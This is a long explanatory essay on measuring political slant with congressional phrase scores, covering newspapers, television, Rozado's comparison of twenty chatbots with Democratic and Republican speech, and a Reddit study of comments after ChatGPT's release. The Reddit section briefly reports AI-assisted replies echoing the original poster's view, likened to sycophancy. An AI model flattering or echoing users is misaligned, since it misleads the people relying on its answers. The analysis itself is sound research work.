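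The text scores were nearly useless for comparing members of the same party. Yan and colleagues trained a model to predict DW-NOMINATE directly, but within each party its predictions had little relation to the actual values. A member's score from speeches also had almost no relation to the same member's score from press releases. Yan and colleagues suggest that members say different things to different audiences, but random noise would produce the same pattern. Either way, the score does not capture a stable trait that distinguishes one Democrat from another. An ideology score based on who follows each member on Twitter agreed with DW-NOMINATE within parties, so flaws in that benchmark alone do not explain the text scores' poor results.

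If this also holds for chatbots, one model might score lower than another only because its answers contain more of the phrases that mark a speaker as a Democrat, even if those answers are no further left.

### Five minutes of television

Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, tested a congressional phrase score on single passages that people had rated. They took transcripts of more than 400,000 news programmes broadcast on six American channels between 2013 and March 2025 and cut them into segments of about 800 words, or five minutes of airtime. Three trained research assistants rated 250 segments from strongly liberal to strongly conservative.

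Like the newspaper index, the phrase score used 1,000 partisan phrases that also occur in the news, here bigrams from the speeches of 2015–16. Dutta and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts legislators' DW-NOMINATE scores from their use of those phrases. For legislators held out of the fitting, predicted and actual scores correlated at r = 0.849. For the television segments, the phrase score correlated with the human ratings at 0.225, explaining about 5% of the variation in the ratings. On a second set of segments, labelled by other people for an earlier study, the correlation was 0.119.

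The change from speech to television does not account for the whole drop. A legislator's score draws on up to two years of speeches, while a segment's score draws on five minutes. The target also changed, from voting records to people's impressions. The 0.849 may also be too high. Dutta and colleagues describe choosing the phrases before fitting the regression, so the held-out legislators' speeches may have influenced the choice.

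Two other methods did far better on the television segments. One was a word-choice model that compares cable news with the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC. It measures how easily an observer could tell from the words alone that a segment came from cable, and its results correlated at 0.819 with the human ratings on the 224 segments it could score. The other was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that Dutta and colleagues used as a grader. Its grades correlated at 0.92 with the human ratings on all 250 segments.

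The selection of segments helps explain why the correlations are so high. GPT-4o first scored 86,131 segments from 0 to 100, and the 250 were then picked to cover each tenth of that scale about equally, except the most liberal tenth, which had only nine segments to choose from. Strongly slanted segments are therefore much more common in the sample than on television, and a wide spread of scores raises correlations.

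Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose human ratings equal GPT-4o's score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 12 points. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29, which gives

r = 29 ÷ √(29² + 12²) = 0.92

If the scores of ordinary segments had a standard deviation of only 12, the same error would give

r = 12 ÷ √(12² + 12²) = 0.71

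The grader is equally accurate in both cases. On the second set of segments, GPT-4o's correlation with the human labels was 0.796. Those labels had only three categories, which also lowers a correlation. The sampling should help any score related to GPT-4o's, including the phrase score. The 0.225 figure therefore probably does not understate how well congressional phrases work on ordinary television.

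### Phrase lists go out of date

Most of the television segments came from years other than 2015–16, and partisan phrases change over time. When Yan and colleagues trained a model on two years of Salon and Townhall articles, its AUC was about 0.89 on articles from the following year and fell further with each later year.

*Media Slant is Contagious* (Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues, 2020) studies the influence of Fox News on local newspapers and estimates separate phrase weights for four periods between 1995 and 2008. It lists each party's 30 most partisan phrases in each period. Of the 60 phrases listed for 1995–97, only 13 are still on the same party's list for 2005–08, including "death tax", "unborn child" and "gun violence". New phrases on the Democratic list include "invade Iraq" and "redeploy troops".

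A phrase can drop off such a list and still lean the same way, but some phrases switch sides. *Supplement to Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) lists "minimum wage" among the ten most Republican phrases of 1987–88. By 2005 it was on the Democratic list of the newspaper index. Procedural phrases can also switch when control of Congress changes, because the majority and the minority conduct different business on the floor. To remove such phrases, Gentzkow and colleagues dropped every bigram that appears in two manuals of parliamentary procedure, along with others that often occur in procedural speeches. Such filters can miss some phrases. Widmer and colleagues also removed procedural phrases, but their two most Republican phrases for 1995–97 are "follow prayer" and "room Russell" (a reference to a Senate office building).

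Even a current phrase can mislead outside Congress. In the congressional speeches of 1995–97, "star wars" was strongly Democratic because Democrats used it as a dismissive name for a missile defence programme. It also appeared 2,847 times in the local newspapers of those years, and many of those mentions were presumably about the films.

Estimating new weights for each period solves the ageing problem for newspapers because each issue has a date. It is less clear what to do for a language model, which is trained on text written over many years.

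### Phrase counting or Congress?

The poor results could come from counting phrases, which ignores context, or from taking the phrases from Congress. A rough comparison in the television study suggests that the source of the words matters much more than the counting. Congressional phrases scored 0.225, while the word-choice model, which also ignores context but learned its words from television, scored 0.819. GPT-4o, which can use context, scored 0.928 on the same 224 segments.

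That comparison may make the word-choice model look better than it is. A measure of how far a segment differs from broadcast news doesn't show whether the segment leans left or right, so the direction must come from something else. If it came from the channel, knowing whether a segment aired on Fox News or its liberal rival MSNBC would account for part of the 0.819.

Models trained on congressional speeches did almost as well on news sites as models trained on other news sites. Yan and colleagues also trained models on one pair of opposed news sites and tested them on another pair. Models trained on the conservative site Breitbart and the liberal *New York Magazine* reached an AUC of 0.706 on Salon and Townhall, compared with 0.67 to 0.69 for models trained on speeches. Other pairings gave between 0.70 and 0.73. Models trained and tested on the same pair reached at least 0.92. The models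 seem to learn a good deal about how particular outlets write, which helps little on other sites.

Methods that read words in context have the same problem. The AUC of Yan and colleagues' neural network, which combines neighbouring words into larger units, fell from 0.81 on speeches to 0.59 on Salon and Townhall, a larger drop than the bigram model's. In *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) found that existing classifiers built on transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, also perform poorly on kinds of text they were not trained on. The main weakness is therefore the mismatch between the texts researchers use to build a score and the texts they apply it to. GPT-4o may avoid much of this mismatch because its training covered many kinds of writing.

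### Why identical speakers can look different

Another error can arise even when phrase scores are applied only to congressional speech. When there are many possible phrases and little speech, chance differences in phrase use look partisan. Gentzkow and colleagues call this finite-sample bias.

If two people each choose at random from the same 1,000 equally likely phrases, nobody can tell from a phrase which of them said it, so the true chance of a correct guess is 50%. But if each speaks only ten phrases, the two sets will usually have no phrase in common. A researcher who takes the counts at face value will then conclude that each phrase belongs to one speaker alone, and that a single phrase is enough to identify the speaker.

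With N phrases from each person, and D different phrases between them, the apparent chance of a correct guess is on average about

½ + D ÷ 4N

| Phrases spoken by each person | Different phrases used by the pair | Apparent chance of a correct guess | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 20 | over 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | about 865 | 72% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 52.5% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 50.25% | 50% |

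Congress is nearer the top of this table than one might expect from its millions of words. In the session of 1873–75, Democrats spoke about 280,000 phrases in total, or 1.3 for each of the roughly 210,000 different phrases that members used. By 2007–08 the ratio for Democrats was about nine. The bias therefore inflates party differences much more in the early sessions, which can hide a real increase. When measured without correcting for this bias, speech appears no more partisan today than in the past.

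Gentzkow and colleagues correct the bias in two ways. The simpler one is to judge each speaker by which phrases are partisan in everyone else's speech, so that a phrase one senator happened to repeat no longer counts as evidence about that senator.

Their preferred method fits a model of speech in which the probability of choosing phrase b is proportional to

exp(α + φK)

Here K is 1 for a Republican and 0 for a Democrat. For each phrase, α reflects how common it is and φ reflects how strongly it leans Republican. The fitting procedure adds a lasso penalty proportional to the size of φ, which keeps φ at exactly zero unless a nonzero value improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. The penalty removes most chance differences but also shrinks some real ones.

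To check the result, a researcher can shuffle the party labels at random and run the procedure again. A sound method should then find almost no partisanship. Gentzkow and colleagues' estimates came close to passing this test. A measure that Peterson and Spirling used for the British House of Commons, however, showed significant partisanship even in invented data where speech was unrelated to party.

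Yan and colleagues tested every model on texts outside its training data, so finite-sample bias does not explain why their models transferred badly. The bias can, however, distort direct comparisons of two chatbots' wording. Without a correction, two batches of answers from the same chatbot would seem to come from different speakers.

### What outlet averages hide

Studies of media slant usually give each outlet one score, but *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) measures the slant of single articles. Two experts rated 3,759 articles from 2019 on a seven-point scale, seeing only the headline and text. Braghieri and colleagues trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to imitate the ratings, and applied it to about a million articles from roughly 100 American outlets.

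They estimated from the experts' own ratings, adjusted for disagreements among the experts, that 70% of the variation in slant was between articles in the same outlet and 30% was between outlets. The average *New York Times* article was 0.88 points to the left of the average Fox News article on the scale. Yet at least half the articles in each outlet were either neutral or leaned the opposite way from the outlet's average. Much of the strong slant was in opinion pieces, of which about 43% scored at least 2 points from the centre, compared with 2% of other articles.

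Outlet averages also understate differences in the slant of what people read. Braghieri and colleagues compared the articles that Republican and Democratic Facebook users clicked on. The gap in slant between the two groups was 53% larger when they scored each article separately than when they used its outlet's average. The gap almost vanished when they used the average slant of each article's topic instead, so the two groups were mostly reading differently slanted articles about the same subjects.

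These findings make the tests by Yan and colleagues harder to interpret, because those tests labelled every Townhall article conservative and every Salon article liberal. If some of those articles were neutral, no method could have detected a slant in them, and the AUC of 0.67 to 0.69 understates how well congressional phrases identify the slant of articles that have one. The size of this problem is unclear. Volf and Simko cite a finding by Baly and colleagues that article labels differ from outlet labels in only about 3% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with Braghieri and colleagues' results. The two sets of labels came from different rating procedures, and perhaps from different kinds of articles.

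People also find single articles hard to judge. The two experts' ratings correlated at only 0.56, rising to 0.72 after a third person replaced one rating wherever the experts disagreed about direction. A phrase score that agrees only moderately with one reader's judgement of a text might therefore do about as well as a second reader.

### Measuring the influence of Fox News

Widmer and colleagues show that a congressional score can still be useful when there is enough text to average. They used the first 80 words of 15.1 million articles that 718 local newspapers published between 2005 and 2008. They used lasso to estimate φ for 14,224 bigrams from congressional speeches of the same years, then scored each article by the average φ of the bigrams it contained from that list. A newspaper's slant was the share of its articles with a score above zero.

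The score classifies single texts poorly. It assigned 64% of speeches to the right party, even though Widmer and colleagues had used those same speeches to estimate it. Always guessing "Democrat" would have been right 55% of the time. The score classified 48% of Fox News transcripts and 34% of MSNBC transcripts as Republican, so a guess at the channel based on one transcript's classification would be right about 57% of the time. The difference between the channels would be clear with a thousand transcripts from each, because chance would typically shift the 14-point gap by only about 2 points.

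Averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones, such as those caused by a region's local topics. To deal with these, Widmer and colleagues used Fox News's channel number, which varies from place to place for largely arbitrary reasons. People watch Fox more where the number is low, but the number should be unrelated to local topics, such as a nearby gas field, that may distort a newspaper's score. The researchers found that an increase of one standard deviation in Fox viewing moved local newspapers to the right by about half a standard deviation. The same shift appeared in stories on local subjects, which Fox does not cover, so the newspapers were not simply copying the channel. The result could still reflect a change in which subjects the papers covered as well as in how they framed them.

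The ten articles that Widmer and colleagues print as examples of extreme scores show why the method needs so much text. Eight of the scores exactly equal the weight of one phrase, so no other listed phrase affected them. Extreme scores tend to go to such articles because a second phrase would usually pull the average towards zero. A report in the *Kansas City Star* on the Democrats' plans for Iraq scored −2.48, the weight of "redeploy troops", because it described what the party's chairman had proposed. An editorial in the *Chattanooga Times Free Press* defending Israel's security wall scored 2.50, among the most Republican scores in the country. Many readers might agree that the editorial was conservative, but its score came from the phrase "harm come", in a sentence about the harm the wall was supposed to cause.

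## Twenty chatbots compared with Democratic and Republican speech

A phrase score needs a lot of text, and a chatbot can supply thousands of answers on request. Rozado took advantage of this in what he describes as the first study to measure political bias in AI systems by comparing their language with that of Congress. He collected text from 20 conversational models, 6 base models and 2 models further trained on deliberately slanted text. All 20 conversational models used language closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans'. He then measured the same models in three other ways, and the results mostly agreed.

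### The phrases and the prompts

The phrases came from the Congressional Record of 2010 to 2022. Rozado removed 409 common English words, along with terms such as "tempore" and "yielded" that members of Congress overuse, and ranked the remaining bigrams by the same chi-square statistic as the newspaper index. To exclude phrases that people seldom use outside Congress, he kept only bigrams that were among the 200,000 most common in a sample of 65,000 *New York Times* articles, 5,000 from each year. He also dropped the 100 most common, which were often generic terms such as "New York". He then kept the 1,000 highest-ranked remaining phrases for each party.

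The newspaper index used 1,000 phrases in total and set no quota for either party. Using 1,000 phrases for each party doesn't guarantee balance, because one party's phrases can still be much more common in ordinary writing than the other's.

Every model answered 30 prompts asking for policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, such as immigration, housing and voting rights. One template was "Discuss ways in which the U.S. could refine its policies concerning", followed by the topic. Every model also answered 15 prompts about each of 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists and leaders of other Western countries. A typical prompt asked for the most important facts about the person.

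That makes 810 texts about policy and 4,350 about people, so biographies are about 84% of each model's texts. They may account for a smaller share of the phrases counted, since a policy recommendation probably contains more of those phrases than a short biography does. But each model has only one phrase score, which covers both kinds of text.

Biographies contain partisan phrases for reasons that have little to do with framing. A factual account of Barack Obama will almost certainly mention the Affordable Care Act, the health law he signed in 2010, and "affordable care" is on the Democratic list. An account of Justice Clarence Thomas, a conservative, may well mention African Americans, a phrase that is also on the Democratic list. An account of a senator who served in the Marine Corps will probably include a Republican phrase, whatever the senator's party.

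### The distance to each party

To compare a model with a party, Rozado calculated how often each used each of the 2,000 phrases, as a share of its total uses of those phrases. If a model uses listed phrases 10,000 times and 200 of those uses are "gun violence", that phrase has a share of 0.02. The shares add up to 1 and form a distribution. As with the newspaper index, the score depends on the mix of partisan phrases, not their total number.

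Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. If p and q are the shares of a phrase in the two distributions, and m is the average of p and q, the divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ p·log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q ÷ m)

with both sums running over all the phrases. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no phrase in common. It can also be read as an amount of information. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two speakers, then reads out one phrase from the chosen speaker. The divergence is how much that phrase reveals, on average, about which speaker it was. A value of 1 means that a single phrase always settles the matter.

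A model's score is the difference between two divergences:

score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

A negative score means the model's mix of phrases is closer to the Democrats', and a positive score means it is closer to the Republicans'. A score of zero means the mix is equally far from both.

An invented example with three phrases shows the arithmetic.

| Phrase | Democrats | Republicans | Model's answers |
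|---|---|---|---|
| gun violence | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| health insurance | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| government spending | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The averages of the model's shares and the Democrats' are 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, for which the formula gives ½(0.0313 + 0.0326), or 0.032. The averages of the model's shares and the Republicans' are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.4, which give ½(0.1483 + 0.1521), or 0.150. The score is 0.032 − 0.150 = −0.118, so the model is on the Democratic side.

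The choice of formula probably matters little. In the version of the study published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado adds that two other ways of comparing the phrase frequencies gave similar results. One used Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, and the other used the logarithms of the frequencies. But all three methods start from the same counts, so a problem with the counts would affect them all.

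### How the questions affect the score

The score of −0.118 could arise without any slanted wording. Suppose a model gets four questions about shootings, four about health insurance and two about the federal budget, and each answer uses the plain name of its subject once. The shares are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, as in the example. The next table shows the effect of changing the questions while the model keeps writing in the same way.

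| Share of questions on guns, insurance and the budget | Score |
|---|---|
| all on guns | −0.522 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | −0.118 |
| one third each | 0 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | +0.118 |

A researcher could therefore change the sign of a model's score by asking it about different topics. Jensen–Shannon divergence does not distinguish differences in topic from differences in wording. *Cross-National Measurement of Polarization in Political Discourse* (2017), for example, uses it to compare how much the parties in the American and Japanese legislatures talk about each topic.

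"Voting rights" is one of the 27 topics in Rozado's study and also one of his examples of a Democratic phrase, so a model that repeats the name of the topic it was asked about will sound like a Democrat. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy estimate that in 2015–16 congressional Democrats used the phrase 62 times per 100,000 phrases, compared with 2 for congressional Republicans. Other topics, such as states' rights, may shift scores toward Republicans. The net effect of all 27 topics and 290 people is unknown.

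"Gun violence" can frame an event as well as name a topic. Gentzkow and colleagues put its use at 74 per 100,000 phrases for Democrats and 3 for Republicans, a gap that seems too large to come only from Democrats raising the subject more often. Tweets offer a better comparison because people can be reacting to the same event. *Analyzing Polarization in Social Media* (2019) sorted tweets about mass shootings by topic and identified the most partisan phrases in each. After the 2015 shooting in Chattanooga, Tennessee, "gun violence" was still among the most Democratic phrases within its topic. Someone who chooses it over "violent crime" or "terrorism" to describe a shooting is framing the event. A phrase count doesn't distinguish that choice from using the phrase to answer a question that already contained it.

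The wording of a question can also change the position a model takes. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They worded each question in two ways, using the terms of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On a five-point scale, the answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points, in the direction of the words used. Changing the wording reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed models.

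Rozado inserted topics with political names into neutral-looking templates. He asked about "second amendment rights", a name that appeals to supporters of gun ownership, but another researcher might have asked about "gun control". If the models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested are a guide, "gun control" would have produced somewhat different answers as well as different phrases.

The study asked every model about the same topics and people, so the choice of questions is a much smaller problem for comparisons between models. It could shift every score to the left, but it cannot easily explain why one model scores further left than another. An exception might be a model that writes unusually long answers about guns and short ones about the budget.

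Rozado published the prompts and all the models' responses, so a researcher could score the answers on each topic, such as immigration, against congressional speeches on the same topic. Tests by Yan and colleagues on opinion sites suggest that this would help, since their models did better when comparing texts on the same topic. The biographies would need separate treatment, because Congress has no obvious equivalent.

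### A strong LeftwingGPT and a weak RightwingGPT

The conversational models all scored on the Democratic side of zero. The base models did too, but much closer to zero. LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which were deliberately slanted, serve as a check because their slant is known in advance, and both scored on the expected side. LeftwingGPT used many more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, whereas RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones.

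Rozado suggests that this lopsided result may have arisen either because LeftwingGPT is the more slanted of the two models or because the Democratic phrases are more common in everyday English. The second explanation is plausible, since "domestic violence" and "unemployment benefits" come up in ordinary life more often than "balanced budget" and "fiscal year". But Rozado calls it speculative, because it is hard to establish what counts as everyday language.

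In an invented example of the second explanation, each party's list counts as a single phrase. The Democratic list accounts for 70% of Democrats' uses of listed phrases, 30% of Republicans' and 60% of those in everyday English. Further training then moves one model 15 percentage points towards the Democratic list and another 15 points away from it.

| Text | Share from the Democratic list | Score |
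|---|---|---|
| Model moved to the left | 75% | −0.150 |
| Everyday English | 60% | −0.059 |
| Halfway between the parties | 50% | 0 |
| Model moved to the right | 45% | +0.029 |

The two models have moved equally far, yet one looks strongly Democratic and the other barely Republican.

A little evidence suggests that Democratic phrases are more common than Republican ones outside Congress. In their study of Fox News, Widmer and colleagues counted how often partisan congressional phrases occurred in local newspapers. For 2005–08, eleven of the most Democratic phrases occurred 7,638 times in total, and eleven of the most Republican 5,484 times, a difference of 39%. Without one Democratic phrase, "gun violence", the difference falls to 6%. The newspapers may also have been slanted, and the phrases counted are not the ones Rozado used.

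The base models may be a better guide to ordinary wording, because they learn only from web text and should use phrases about as often as they occur online. If web text is politically neutral on average, the base models' mild Democratic score marks roughly where neutral text falls on this scale, and only the remaining distance to the conversational models needs a political explanation. That assumption is doubtful. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to label samples of the training data of three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of between 1.66 and 6.29. A base model's phrase score therefore cannot show whether its Democratic phrases come from everyday English or from slanted sources.

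### The check against news outlets

Rozado tested the method on about a million articles that 48 American news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. He compared the scores with ratings from AllSides, a company that places outlets on a five-step scale from left to right, and found a correlation of 0.80. Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with readers' ratings.

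The improvement may be partly due to the outlets. Outlets that range from the far left to the far right of the news business are easier to put in order than a few dozen local dailies, many of which have no strong politics. The amount of text also helps. Each unit in the analysis is one outlet in one year, and there are at most 336 units (some years were missing), so they average about 3,000 articles or more. Each model produced a similar number of texts, 5,160, though these are perhaps shorter. The poor results that Dutta and colleagues got for five-minute television segments are therefore less of a concern here.

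Counting each outlet seven times, once per year, overstates the amount of evidence because an outlet's politics rarely change much from one year to the next. If the true sample size is 48 outlets, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.67 to 0.88. Treating the 336 outlet-years as independent would narrow it to about 0.76 to 0.84. Even with the wider interval, the correlation is respectable, and the method can clearly put news outlets in roughly the right order.

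The method's correlation with AllSides may partly reflect which topics outlets choose to cover. A conservative site may run more stories about the southern border and a liberal one more about voting rights, and a score that detected only this difference could still correlate highly with AllSides. Rozado's prompts named the topic or the person, so the models had no such choice and this difference hardly exists between them.

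Like any correlation, the 0.80 also doesn't test whether the zero point is in the right place. Moving the zero point could change the finding that all 20 conversational models are closer to the Democrats, but not the order of the models or the finding that conversational models are further left than base models.

### Three other measures of the same models

The other measures do not count phrases, so they would not share an error caused by everyday English.

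Rozado had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each of the models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Each model's score is the average of its labels, coded as −1, 0 and +1 respectively. All the conversational models gave mainly left-leaning recommendations. The base models also leaned left, but generally less strongly. The two slanted models mostly matched their intended politics.

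This is a form of stance classification, so it can detect an answer that recommends a left-wing policy in neutral words. The prompts may still have tilted the results. Asking how the government could improve its housing policy invites proposals for government action, and in the United States many such proposals are left-leaning. The study also reports no comparison of GPT-4o-mini's labels with those of human readers, so the labels may reflect a different political centre from the public's.

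The same grader labelled the sentiment of each text towards the public figure it was about as negative, neutral or positive. Rozado classified politicians and judges as left or right using Wikipedia, and journalists using a list from the news outlet Politico. The conversational models wrote more positively about people on the left, and the sentiment of their texts about people on the right varied more. Base models showed a much milder difference in the same direction.

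Differences in people's actual records complicate this measure. A fair account of a president who resigned over a scandal will be more negative than one of a president who did not. These differences may largely cancel out across 290 people, but they affect smaller lists more. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) reports that models gave the Democrats 600 positive associations and the Republicans 43. It also found a positive-bias rate of 93.0% for three Democratic leaders (Biden, Obama and Kennedy) and 6.2% for three Republican ones (Trump, Nixon and Bush). Some of the gap between the leaders must be due to Nixon's reputation, which is poor among historians of many political views. Individual reputations do not explain the gap between the parties as easily.

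Each model took three political orientation tests ten times each: the Political Compass Test, the Political Spectrum Quiz and the Political Coordinates Test. All three place respondents on an economic axis and a social one. The conversational models averaged left of centre on both. The base models scored close to the centre, although their results on the other measures were mildly left-wing.

| Measure | Texts used | Conversational models | Base models |
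|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan phrases | policy and people | closer to Democrats | closer to Democrats, but much less so |
| Viewpoints | policy | mainly left-leaning | mainly left-leaning, generally milder |
| Sentiment | people | warmer towards the left | slightly warmer towards the left |
| Orientation tests | answers to questionnaires | left of centre | near the centre |

### Why the measures disagree on base models

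Rozado thinks the disagreement may arise because base models often answer questionnaires incoherently. He tried to reduce the problem by placing a few neutral questions and answers at the start of each prompt, so the model could continue the pattern. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that base versions of Meta's Llama and of OLMo, an open model, gave no "yes" or "no" answers without examples.

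Incoherent answers can pull a model's average score toward the centre as well as add noise. Suppose a base model would score −0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1 if it answered every question coherently, but it answers 60% of them at random. Its average will be about −0.2. Repeating the questionnaire a thousand times would make that figure more precise but no closer to −0.5. A result near the centre may therefore mean that a model has no lean, or that it has one that shows in few of its answers.

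Ceron and colleagues tested base models for political leanings with far more repetition. They used 239 policy statements from European voting advice websites, which help voters find the party that matches their views. Each statement appeared in 6 versions with 12 different instructions, and the models answered each combination 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. Most of the base models had consistent stances, and these resembled the stances in their training data, with a correlation of 0.88 across eight policy issues. This supports the three measures on which base models lean left, although chance can strongly affect a correlation over so few issues.

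The same study offers a possible reason why conversational models lean further left. The researchers could examine the data from each stage of OLMo 3's training. In the main body of web text, left-leaning documents were 1.77 times as common as right-leaning ones. They were 6.28 times as common in the examples used to teach the model to follow instructions, and 4.46 times as common in the data on preferred answers. But the later datasets contain a smaller proportion of political text, and an imbalance in the data does not prove an effect on the model.

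*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* found that instruction training had only a small or moderate effect on answers to most political questions, and in several cases reversed the direction of the lean. So it is still unclear how much of the difference between base and conversational models comes from later training. Rozado allows that later training might be entirely neutral, and that the base models' incoherence might hide a lean they already had.

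### Combining the four measures

Rozado argues for using several methods because every one of them, including his own, is open to criticism. In his short summary of the study, he says that combining methods makes up for their individual weaknesses and should give a more reliable picture.

He combined the four results by converting each into a z-score, the model's distance from the average model in standard deviations, and averaging each model's z-scores. By this measure, the least slanted conversational models were Google's Gemma 1.1 2B and xAI's Grok Beta. The most slanted were Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, followed by Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral and OpenAI's GPT-4o. All the base models ranked as less slanted than Gemma 1.1 2B.

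Averaging works best when the measures make unrelated errors. With four such measures, the random error in the average is half that of a single one. If half of the error variance is common to all four, the average still has about 79% of a single measure's error. Rozado's measures overlap because the phrase, viewpoint and sentiment scores use the same texts, and GPT-4o-mini did the labelling for the last two. An unusual feature of the prompts could affect all three.

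Converting the results to z-scores also makes zero stand for the average model instead of the political centre. The combined score can therefore rank the models, but only the four original results can show whether they lean left. For conversational models, the evidence of a left lean is fairly strong, because all four measures indicate one and only the phrase score depends on how common each party's vocabulary is.

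The table lists models from the same family, smaller ones first, to show a pattern in the ranking that is relevant to the problem of incoherence. The "B" in model names stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Family | Ranks (1 = least slanted, 20 = most) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 | 2B: 1, 7B: 16 |
| Llama 2 | 7B: 4, 13B: 9, 70B: 11 |
| Llama 3 | 8B: 12, 70B: 14 |
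| Mistral | 7B: 3, Mixtral 8x7B: 7 |
| Claude 3 | Haiku: 13, Opus: 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Flash: 20, Pro: 19 |

In the four open-weight families, the larger model always ranks as more slanted. Small models write less coherently, so they may rank as less slanted partly because they fail to express any consistent view. Chatterjee found something similar with the Political Compass Test, on which the larger conversational models leaned left and libertarian, though he limits that conclusion to models that engage reliably with the statements. In the Claude and Gemini families, whose smallest models were already capable, larger models rank as less slanted.

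Rozado notes that a different mixture of methods might produce a different ranking. The choice of equal weights also matters. It gives three quarters of the total weight to policy positions, sentiment and questionnaires, and someone who cares mainly about partisan framing would have little reason to weight them so heavily.

### Newer models

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them several times. There seems to be no published repeat of the phrase comparison on models from 2026. Rozado's April 2025 update, *New Results of State-of-the-art LLMs*, covered only questionnaires. He gave four political orientation tests to the latest models at the time and found them still left of centre, with xAI's Grok-3 the closest to the centre. Repeating the phrase comparison would also require newer speeches, because the original list ends in 2022.

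Other researchers and journalists have tested newer models with methods similar to the remaining three measures. The closest to the viewpoint measure is a *Washington Post* investigation of June 2026, which put political questions to six models. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, which leaned left. Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, also leaned left more often than not. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the *Post*'s methodology is unsound.

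If the result for Gemini is roughly right, Rozado's 2024 ranking is out of date. Two Gemini models were the most slanted of the 20 he tested, while a later Gemini was the most even-handed of the six the *Post* tested. The tests differ, so the contrast doesn't prove that Google's models changed, but it is a reason not to apply the ranking to a company's current products.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (November 2026) comes closest to the sentiment measure. It gave models real social media posts by politicians and recorded whether the models supported or opposed each one. On American posts, most of the models, including GPT-5.6, favoured the Democrats and opposed the Republicans. The Republicans were the governing party in the data, so the American results alone cannot distinguish a preference for Democrats from a preference for whichever party is in opposition.

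Brookings gave chatbots two quizzes and found little change in any chatbot's answers except Grok's as politics in Washington shifted. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions on the quizzes. A phrase index could still score such models, since they write about taxes, guns and senators when users ask.

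## Reddit comments before and after the release of ChatGPT

In their 2026 study *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang and colleagues applied a phrase index to Reddit comments, which are much shorter than the thousands of texts Rozado had from each chatbot. They concluded that political discussion on Reddit became more polarised after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. But at least half of the comments score exactly zero, and the reported polarisation is probably a side effect of how the study sorted commenters into liberals and conservatives.

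### Comparing two winters

The comments come from r/politics, Reddit's largest forum for political news, which has about 8.8 million members. Wang and colleagues collected 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 authors from September 2022 through February 2023 and from the same months a year earlier. They measured how much slant changed after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and subtracted the change after the same date in the previous year. This method, called difference-in-differences, is meant to remove changes that happen every winter.

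The phrase list was rebuilt from the 2021 Congressional Record, so it is less out of date than the 2005 list. Democratic phrases include "gun violence" and "American rescue plan", and Republican ones include "illegal immigrants" and "gas prices". "Federal income tax" appears on both parties' printed lists. Each comment gets a score between −1 (liberal) and +1 (conservative).

Wang and colleagues then averaged each author's scores from 1 June to 1 December 2021 and labelled authors liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by the sign of that average. They labelled the remaining 59.4% of authors neutral, and this group wrote only 17.9% of the comments.

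After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning authors shifted by −0.0030 relative to the year before, and comments by conservative-leaning authors by +0.0026. Comments by neutral authors hardly changed. The standard deviation across comments is 0.035, so both shifts are less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues still call the shift substantial, because 0.003 is enough to move the median comment in either group into the most extreme 30%. That move is less impressive than it sounds, because so many comments score at or near zero that a tiny change moves a comment past a large share of the others.

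Wang and colleagues' explanation is that AI-assisted comments echo the post they answer. These replies moved towards the original author's political side more than replies that seemed to be human did. The echo reinforced the shared view when both authors were on the same side and had a moderating effect when they were on opposite sides, though the moderating effect was weaker overall. Wang and colleagues compare the echo to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

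A reply that repeats "gun violence" from the original post scores as Democratic even if it opposes gun control. The replies that the study treats as AI-assisted are also longer on average, so they have more room to repeat a phrase.

### Guessing who used ChatGPT

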